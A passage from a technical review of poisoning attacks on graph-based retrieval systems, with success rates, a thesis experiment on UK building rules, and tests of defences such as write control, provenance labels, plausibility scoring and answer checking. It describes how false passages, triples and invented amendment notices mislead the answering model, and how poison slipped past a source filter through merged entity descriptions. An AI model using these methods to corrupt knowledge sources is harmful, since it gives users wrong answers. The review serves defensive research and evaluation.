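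D measures how many links the entity has in the community, C measures how often it lies on the shortest path between other entities, and L is the length of the community's summary. The attack favours a well-connected entity in a community with a short summary. It then ranks the text chunks about that entity and its neighbours, and GPT-4o rewrites the top few. The attack succeeded 55.8% of the time with one edited chunk, 81.3% with two and 91.2% with three. Further edits added little.

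The attack's success rate was highest on the text of *The Little Prince*, at 93.1%. It was 89.5% on Wikipedia's page about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and 91.2% on its page about the Japanese asset price bubble. Each text had only 20 to 30 questions, so a single question changes the rate by three to five percentage points. The paper highlights a case in which changing 48 of 94,496 words was enough, but 48 was the minimum for that text and the average was 155.

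Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the system's graph, but the scores depend on the graph's links and summaries. An attacker who can read the source text could presumably build a similar graph with the same software. This is realistic if the system uses a few public pages, but much less so if it uses a private collection.

Their untargeted attack damages the graph as a whole. Extraction software has to link "the pilot" in one sentence to "he" in the next when both refer to the same person. The attack makes such references vaguer or changes the form of a name, so the software splits one entity into several and reasoning paths break. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. The edits changed 32 words in *The Little Prince* and 60 of the 134,072 words in Wikipedia's page on the Russo-Ukrainian War.

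All of these accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test used about 20 questions and that nine fewer were answered correctly. Extraction also varies from run to run, so a graph rebuilt from unchanged text would differ from the original. The paper doesn't report by how much. Replacing words with synonyms, which also required a new graph, lowered accuracy on Microsoft GraphRAG only to 85%, so rebuilding is unlikely to explain most of the fall to 50%.

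This attack has no close equivalent among direct attacks on triples. The edited sentences can all still be true, so a reviewer who checked each one would find no false claim to revert.

### A matched test on building rules

Yingyan He's master's thesis from November 2026, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, compared a text-level and a graph-level attack on LightRAG with a DeepSeek model. The system answered 150 questions about UK building rules, most of them about exact values such as the minimum width of a stair. Each attack had five passages per question.

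The text-level attack followed PoisonedRAG. Its poisoned text was a copy of the question followed by a paragraph that stated a wrong value in the style of a regulation. The graph-level attack followed GRAGPoison. It took an entity that also occurred in another part of the rules and added a relation with a conflicting claim about where the rule applied. This attack could not be built for seven questions, which counted as failures.

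An answer counted as a success for the attack only if it contained the attacker's value, contained none of the required correct values and wasn't a refusal. The system answered each question three times, and at least two of the answers had to meet these criteria for the attack to succeed on that question. The text-level attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%) and the graph-level attack on 22 (15%).

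| | Graph-level attack succeeded | Graph-level attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Text-level attack succeeded | 13 | 20 |
| Text-level attack failed | 9 | 108 |

McNemar's significance test uses only the 29 questions on which the attacks had different results. If both attacks were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss, and the text-level attack would win 20 or more of them about 3% of the time. Yingyan He had predicted before the experiment that the graph-level attack would do better, and the data contradict that. They don't firmly establish that the text-level attack is better, because the thesis had seven main hypotheses and correcting for that many required a probability below 0.7%.

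The design may also have favoured the text-level attack. To keep the comparison clean, the graph-level passages left out any claim of a recent change, the most effective part of GRAGPoison's false stories. They also disputed where a rule applied instead of stating a wrong number outright, although an attack counted as successful only if the attacker's number appeared in the answer. The attacks were closer on a looser measure, with the correct value disappearing from about 61% of the answers under the text-level attack and 51% under the graph-level one.

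Repetition mattered more with poisoned text than with false triples. Even a single text-level passage reached the model every time, but the attack's success rate rose from 13% with one passage to 16% with three and 24% with five. The extra passages increased the attacker's share of the cited sources from about 22% to 42%. When RoG received more false triples for the same target answers, the effect soon levelled off.

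In a smaller experiment in the thesis, Yingyan He planted invented notices of a 2026 amendment for three rules and collected 18 answers. All 18 repeated the false value as the current one, but the strict scoring counted none as a success because each also mentioned the true value, typically as the older rule. A reader planning a staircase would still have used the wrong width. False updates are the main technique of CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG and KEPo, so similarly strict scoring could seriously underestimate these attacks.

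The results come from one system, one answering model and one set of official documents, and the thesis's author wrote the questions. More importantly, both attacks entered the system as ordinary documents. LightRAG also passes the original text to the answering model, and 428 of 429 answers under the graph-level attack cited at least one planted passage. "Text-level" and "graph-level" therefore describe how the attacker wrote the passages, not how they entered the system. The experiment can't show whether someone with write access to a graph would do better by planting a triple or a passage.

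A direct comparison would need a system that searches both a graph and documents. The tester would insert the same false claim as a triple in one run and as a passage in another, with the same questions and scoring. No published experiment appears to have done this.

### Why success rates from different papers can't be ranked

PoisonedRAG is the best example, because so many teams have tested it or a close copy.

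| Tested by | What the system searched | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2.7 million passages, with five poisoned per question | The target answer appears in the output | 97% |
| Lu and colleagues | About 120 genuine passages, with one poisoned per question | A model judges that the answer has newly adopted the target answer | 30% to 46% |
| *GraphRAG under Fire* | A graph extracted for MuSiQue | The answer is wrong | 57.6% |
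| *KEPo* | A graph extracted for MuSiQue | A model judges that the output supports the target answer | 53.6% with local search, 6.3% with global |
| Wen and colleagues | Graphs extracted from three long texts | A model judges that the answer is the poisoned one | 70.4% on average |
| Yingyan He | Building rules, as text and as an extracted graph | The target value replaces the correct one in at least two of three answers | 22% |

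One method's success rate ranges from 6% to 97%, so a gap of 20 or 30 points between attacks tested in different papers may not reflect a difference between the attacks themselves. GRAGPoison's rate also varies widely. Against Microsoft GraphRAG on MuSiQue questions, it was 89.2% in the paper that introduced the attack, but 80.2% with local search and 6.7% with global search in the KEPo paper.

Comparing attacks within one paper is safer, but their ranking may not hold for another kind of system. In KEPo's tests, the four attacks were within half a point of each other on plain text but up to 32 points apart on a graph searched locally. The same caution applies to the rates for false triples against RoG or GCR. Even if the rate is 97% for passages and lower for triples, text may not be the weaker point of a system that uses both.

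## How to defend a graph, and how to judge a defence

An operator can try to stop a false triple at any point between the edit to the graph and the final answer, and the table follows that order. The hardest false triples to catch are like those Zhao and colleagues built, which link two existing entities of the right types in a plausible claim.

| Defence | False triples it can stop | False triples it misses |
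|---|---|---|
| Control of writes | Any triple from someone without permission, however plausible | Triples from authorised accounts, imported data or poisoned documents |
| Provenance | Triples from unknown or distrusted sources | Triples from a trusted source that is wrong or compromised |
| Type rules and contradiction checks | Wrong types, or a second value where only one is possible | Well-typed triples on relations that allow several values |
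| Plausibility scores | Claims that the scoring model knows to be false | Believable claims and facts about private matters |
| Filtering at retrieval | Triples that clash with the rest of the evidence | Triples that support each other or outnumber the true ones |
| A second source | Claims that the other source contradicts | Claims that the other source doesn't cover or has copied |
| Verification of the answer | Few, because it mainly catches claims that the model invented | Any triple that supports the wrong answer |

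### Control of writes

In the software graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked, the tools that let AI agents query the graph could also write to it. Making those tools read-only closes that route completely. This usually takes one change to the database connection, and it works even if no person or model detects the false fact. An attacker can still go through the software that loads the data, an administrator's account or a compromised supplier. Agents with a legitimate reason to write would need a separate route.

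Operators can't control who edits Wikidata, but they can choose which of its statements to copy. If they copied only statements at least a day old, they would exclude a false triple that editors remove within an hour. Nobody appears to have tested such a delay, and it wouldn't stop a believable falsehood that survives for months.

Some systems let every user add to the graph. For example, an AI agent with a shared graph memory extracts facts from its conversations and may later use them to answer someone else. In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) poisoned such a memory with one ordinary chat message per topic, and the agent gave the attacker's answer to 93.8% of the target questions. To test a defence, they had a language model reword each poisoned message before the system stored it. In a smaller sample, the attack succeeded 91.3% of the time with and without rewording, presumably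 because the new wording kept the false claim.

### Provenance for each triple

Provenance is a record of where a triple came from and who added it. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose that graph tools return this record with every result, so that an agent can distinguish nodes created by the normal import software from nodes created by hand. They expect this would have exposed all five of their attacks that created nodes. Their sixth attack changed the properties of a genuine node. A cryptographic signature could expose that change because the new properties would no longer match the signature, but the team did not test either defence.

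They did test a simpler record, a snapshot of the graph from before the attack. Agents that saw both versions flagged the invented function as suspicious because it was missing from the snapshot. The snapshot didn't help against changed properties, and three models still accepted the false claim in 97% to 100% of trials. The models treated the change as a normal software update. In a graph that grows every day, flagging everything new would also catch many genuine additions.

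*GraphRAG under Fire* tested source labels on a graph extracted from documents. Each passage received a trustworthiness score, 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. The labels cut GRAGPoison's success rate on MuSiQue questions from 89.2% to 45.7%, the largest effect of any defence tested.

That test assumes somebody already knows which sources deserve the lower score, and finding that out is the hard part in practice. Even with such good labels, almost half of the attacks succeeded, because the system still stored and retrieved the low-rated passages and the model could still use them in its answers. With labels that reliable, it would be safer to leave the low-rated passages out of the graph.

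### Rules, contradictions and plausibility

In the invented graph around Lake Orlo, a type rule would reject a triple that gives a footballer as the lake's location, but it would accept (Varnia, currency, dorin) because the dorin is a currency.

A contradiction check would catch the currency triple if the graph already contains (Varnia, currency, crown) and the rules allow one currency per country. It would not catch (Chile, official language, Dutch), since a country can have several official languages. It also fails when the true triple is missing from the graph, because the false one then has nothing to contradict.

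Finding a conflict doesn't reveal which triple is false. The literature review in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* describes a 2026 protocol that settles conflicts by date and confidence before a relation enters the graph. If such a rule favours the newest claim, it could help an attacker, since several of the strongest text attacks disguise their false claims as recent updates. The memory system in *ShadowMerge* is weak for the opposite reason, because it stores both values and leaves the model to choose between them when it answers.

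Another approach is to estimate whether each triple is true. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, have a language model check whether the head and tail exist and whether the relation between them holds, then give the triple a score from 0 to 10. For instance, Albert Einstein and the Nobel Prize in Physics are both real, but Einstein was not the prize's first recipient. When a question arrives, the system ranks each triple by

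α × (similarity to the question) + (1 − α) × (credibility)

where α is between 0 and 1, and builds reasoning paths from the highest-ranked triples. The table shows exact match with Llama 3 8B as the answering model. In the ideal setting, the credibility scores presumably reflect which documents the testers had planted.

| Method | False documents per question | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
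|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text retrieval | 0 | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary text retrieval | 1 | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 1 | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| ReliableRAG, scores from a model | 1 | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG without the scoring step | 1 | 37.8% | 30.1% | 17.2% |

Compared with the version without scoring, ideal scores added 12 to 16 points, while scores from a model added at most 2.5 points and nothing on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of the practical benefit therefore came from splitting documents into triples and linking them into paths, and very little from recognising false triples. A stronger scoring model might do better, but it would still have little information about a private graph. A plausibility check also missed four-fifths of AURA's false triples.

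Filters that look for unnatural wording are weaker still. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, a filter based on perplexity (how surprising the text is) did little better than chance at identifying poisoned passages written by GPT-4o. Passages written by a Llama model were slightly easier to spot, but catching 80% of them also meant rejecting 60% of the genuine text. The attack in *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026), which also targets graph-based retrieval, evaded a perplexity filter in over 99% of cases. A bare triple has almost no wording for such a filter to examine.

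### Filtering at retrieval

Rewording the user's question before the search can disrupt attacks that copy the question into a poisoned passage. It barely affects attacks on a graph, because the search still finds the same entities and relations. Five rewordings per question lowered GRAGPoison's success rate by at most 2.9 points, and the attack in *Hop-Decayed Influence* evaded this defence in over 99% of cases.

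According to Yingyan He's review, HoG-GRAG, a 2026 defence by Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, splits a question into an ordered series of smaller ones, looks for inconsistencies at each step and removes the suspect entities and relations. For the Lake Orlo question, the first step would find only Varnia, and the second would find two currencies, the crown and the dorin. This narrows the search for the false triple to the last link. The system still needs another reason to remove the dorin rather than the crown, and two answers are not suspicious when a question can have several.

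RAGuard, also from 2026, was designed for text. It removes one retrieved document at a time and flags any whose removal changes the answer. Yingyan He reports that this filter eliminated the attack in Kumar and colleagues' own tests. On a graph, it might miss answers supported by more than one false path. In the Michelle Bachelet example, two false paths led to German, so removing either one might not have changed the answer.

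An older method divides the retrieved passages into groups, answers from each group separately and combines the answers. This protects the result only if the false evidence is a minority, and six of the nine different triples that RoG retrieved for the Bachelet question were false. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these filters on triples like those Zhao and colleagues inserted.

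### A second source, and warnings to the model

A source outside the attacker's control can expose a false triple that looks correct in the graph. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues let agents search the program's source code as well as the graph, blind trust in the graph fell from 100% to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 25% for GPT-5 mini.

A model can show no blind trust and still sometimes miss the problem. Gemini pointed out the contradiction in nine of ten trials and rejected the claim in the other. Claude did one or the other in six trials and gave mixed answers in four. The samples are also small, so a model that blindly trusted the graph 20% of the time would still show no blind trust in about one of every nine sets of ten trials.

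The code search worked because it returned a clear "not found", whereas the programmers' task records merely lacked any mention of the safety check. The second source must also be independent, since a copy of the poisoned graph would repeat the error. Here, an attacker would also have had to plant code in the program, where other programmers normally review changes.

Warnings in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, had no measurable effect. One warning told the agents to "independently verify all tool responses". The models acknowledged the warnings in their reasoning and then accepted the false data.

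Asking a model to reconsider worked only when the question named the threat. When asked whether an attacker could have inserted the particular function, three models changed their conclusion in 97% to 100% of trials with tools. An operator who already suspected that function could check it without asking a model. The team give no false alarm rate for this question, so the models may have been agreeing with the suggestion. A general request to look for unreliable data raised alarms at the same rate on clean and poisoned data, which was 100% for Claude, 97% for GPT-5 mini and 73% for Gemini.

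### Making the answering model more resistant

*GraphRAG under Fire* loosened the prompt so that the model could draw more on its own knowledge, which lowered GRAGPoison's success rate by only 1 to 6 points. It also generated three answers per question and looked for differences in the reasoning. This check stopped roughly a tenth of the attacks on geography and medicine and was ineffective on cybersecurity. It cannot detect a false triple that persuades the model every time, because the reasoning is then consistent across the answers.

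Training a model on corrupted graphs can help more. In *DMI-RAG*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of clean and corrupted graphs, teaching it to prefer answers that the clean graphs supported and to recognise damage to a graph's structure. They then corrupted 30% of a graph drawn from Wikidata by inserting, deleting and altering links in equal shares. Their model's exact-match score on HotpotQA fell from 46.2% to 39.8%, while the best alternative fell from 43.1% to 30.2% and ordinary fine-tuning from 38.2% to 19.5%.

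Most attackers couldn't corrupt anywhere near 30% of a graph, but corruption on that scale may also be easier to recognise than a few triples that complete one plausible path. Fei and colleagues report that attackers who knew about the training did no better, but they support this with how often the system detected the corruption, not how many wrong answers it gave. Training also can't teach a model which of two plausible claims about an unfamiliar company is true.

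The last chance to catch an error is after the model has written its answer. A verifier can compare each sentence with the retrieved evidence and reject any that the evidence doesn't support. This catches claims the model made up, but not wrong answers that accurately reflect poisoned evidence.

### Three defences in eight combinations

Yingyan He tested three defences separately and in every combination on the LightRAG system for UK building rules. The index contained the graph-level attack on 72 questions, and another 78 questions were clean. The system answered each question three times.

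- The source filter ranks chunks of text partly by provenance. A chunk gains one point if its file is on the official list and another if the file's digital fingerprint matches. It loses a point if the system can't trace it to the list. Every genuine chunk scored 2 and every planted chunk scored −1, which kept the planted chunks out of the prompt.
- The graph check compares values in the retrieved relations with a table of 145 official values and removes relations that contradict it.
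- The answer check uses a small model to test whether the cited evidence supports each sentence of the answer. If it can't confirm a sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to read the original rules. This counts as a refusal.

| Defences | Attack success rate | Refused, attacked questions | Correct, attacked questions | Correct, clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
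| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Source filter and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Source filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Graph check and answer check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | about 26% |

Accuracy here counts refusals as wrong. The clean figure for all three defences is calculated from the thesis's totals for individual answers, while the other figures use the majority of three answers.

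The thesis set out to at least halve the attack success rate. Six of the seven defended combinations did so, but only two of those six left the system useful. The source filter doubled accuracy on attacked questions without refusing any. It did not check whether claims were true, and it worked because its list included every genuine document and no planted ones. A variant that searched the graph differently to detect unusual chunks lost 32 points of clean accuracy.

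The graph check made no measurable difference. Its table covered about half of the questions, and the planted passages disputed where a rule applied instead of giving a number that the table could contradict.

The answer check lowered the attack success rate largely by refusing to answer. In this batch, it never found a contradiction and refused only when it could not confirm a sentence. LightRAG cites whole files, so the checker compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks. A better-targeted check might refuse less often, so the experiment is a poor guide to answer checking in general.

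Without the source filter, the checker's confidence was also misleading. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it assigned higher confidence to the correct one only 21% of the time, because the poisoned evidence supported the wrong answers.

The defences also affected one another, which testing each one separately would not have shown. The source filter raised accuracy on attacked questions by 44 points on its own, but by only 15 when the answer check was also on, because the answer check withheld many answers that would have been correct.

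### How poison passed the source filter

The source filter removed every planted chunk from the prompt, but the attack still succeeded in five of 216 answers. None of the five cited a planted document. The attack's remaining route was the descriptions that LightRAG attaches to entities and relations.

LightRAG writes these descriptions when it builds the graph, before anyone asks a question. If several documents mention the same entity, it merges their statements about it into one description. Suppose a genuine document gives a minimum width for a stair and a planted one says the rule covers only certain buildings. The merged description can contain both statements, with no record of which document either came from. None of the three defences inspects the descriptions. The source filter runs later and examines only chunks of text, the graph check looks for contradictory values in relations,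 and the answer check examines cited evidence.

Yingyan He took two questions on which the attack had succeeded despite the filter and examined the full prompt three times for each. The false claim appeared in the relation descriptions all six times, in the entity descriptions four times, and never in the text chunks.

Yingyan He confirmed the route with a genuine document, adding a 2026 amendment to the index and writing 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered three correctly without the amendment and 16 with it on the official list. When the amendment was in the index but not on the list, the filter blocked all of its chunks, yet the system still answered 17 correctly. The amendment had distinctive wording for 16 of the questions, and for 14 of those the wording reached the model through the descriptions.

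The filter therefore gives less protection than its design suggests, and blocking a genuine document does less harm than expected. To get the intended protection, an operator can check documents before the software extracts anything from them. Keeping a separate description for each source would also help, because removing a document would then remove everything derived from it.

### Two defences with the same attack success rate

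In the invented example below, defences A and B are each tested on 100 attacked questions and 100 clean ones, and each question has one correct answer.

| Outcome | A, attacked | B, attacked | A, clean | B, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target answer | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 80 | 20 | 84 | 25 |
| Other wrong answer | 13 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| Refusal | 2 | 75 | 2 | 72 |

A and B both have an attack success rate of 5%, and their accuracy is also similar if we leave out refusals. On attacked questions, A gets 80 of its 98 answers right (82%) and B gets 20 of its 25 right (80%). If we count refusals as wrong, A's accuracy is 80% and B's is 20%. B is also more likely to mislead a user who gets an answer to an attacked question, because 5 of its 25 answers are the attacker's, compared with 5 of 98 for A.

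Refusing can still be the better policy when mistakes are dangerous. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. On clean questions, A scores 84 − 14c and B scores 25 − 3c, so B is better only if c is above about 5.4. On attacked questions, the threshold is about 4.6. An operator answering questions about drug doses might accept more refusals to avoid wrong answers, but the attack success rate alone is not enough to calculate these thresholds.

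### What an evaluation should report

- The attack budget, stated per answer, per question and per graph. A defence that copes with general corruption of 30% of a graph may still fail against 20 triples aimed at one question.
- Retrieval, meaning the share of attacked questions for which false material reached the model. This count must include entity and relation descriptions, not only triples and passages.
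- Adoption, meaning how often the target answer then appeared in the output, and whether the correct answer appeared beside it.
- Refusals, reported separately for attacked and clean questions.
- Clean accuracy with and without the defence, counting refusals as wrong.
- Effects on untargeted questions in the same poisoned graph. Under Yingyan He's text-level attack, accuracy on 150 untargeted questions fell by 4 points, with 13 answers lost and 7 gained, which could be chance. The attack in *Hop-Decayed Influence* affected between 3.4 and 6 questions for each change it made, so an evaluation that gives every question its own graph could miss much of the damage.
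- Results against an attacker who knows the defence. Yingyan He tried three such attacks, one for each defence. One made the planted passages look more relevant, another moved the false value to a rule outside the official table, and the third put a supporting sentence beside each false claim. None did better than the original attack, but the source filter blocked all planted chunks whatever they contained, and the attacker couldn't revise a passage after seeing it fail. Nobody tested passages written specifically to survive in the entity descriptions, which was the route the defences had left open.
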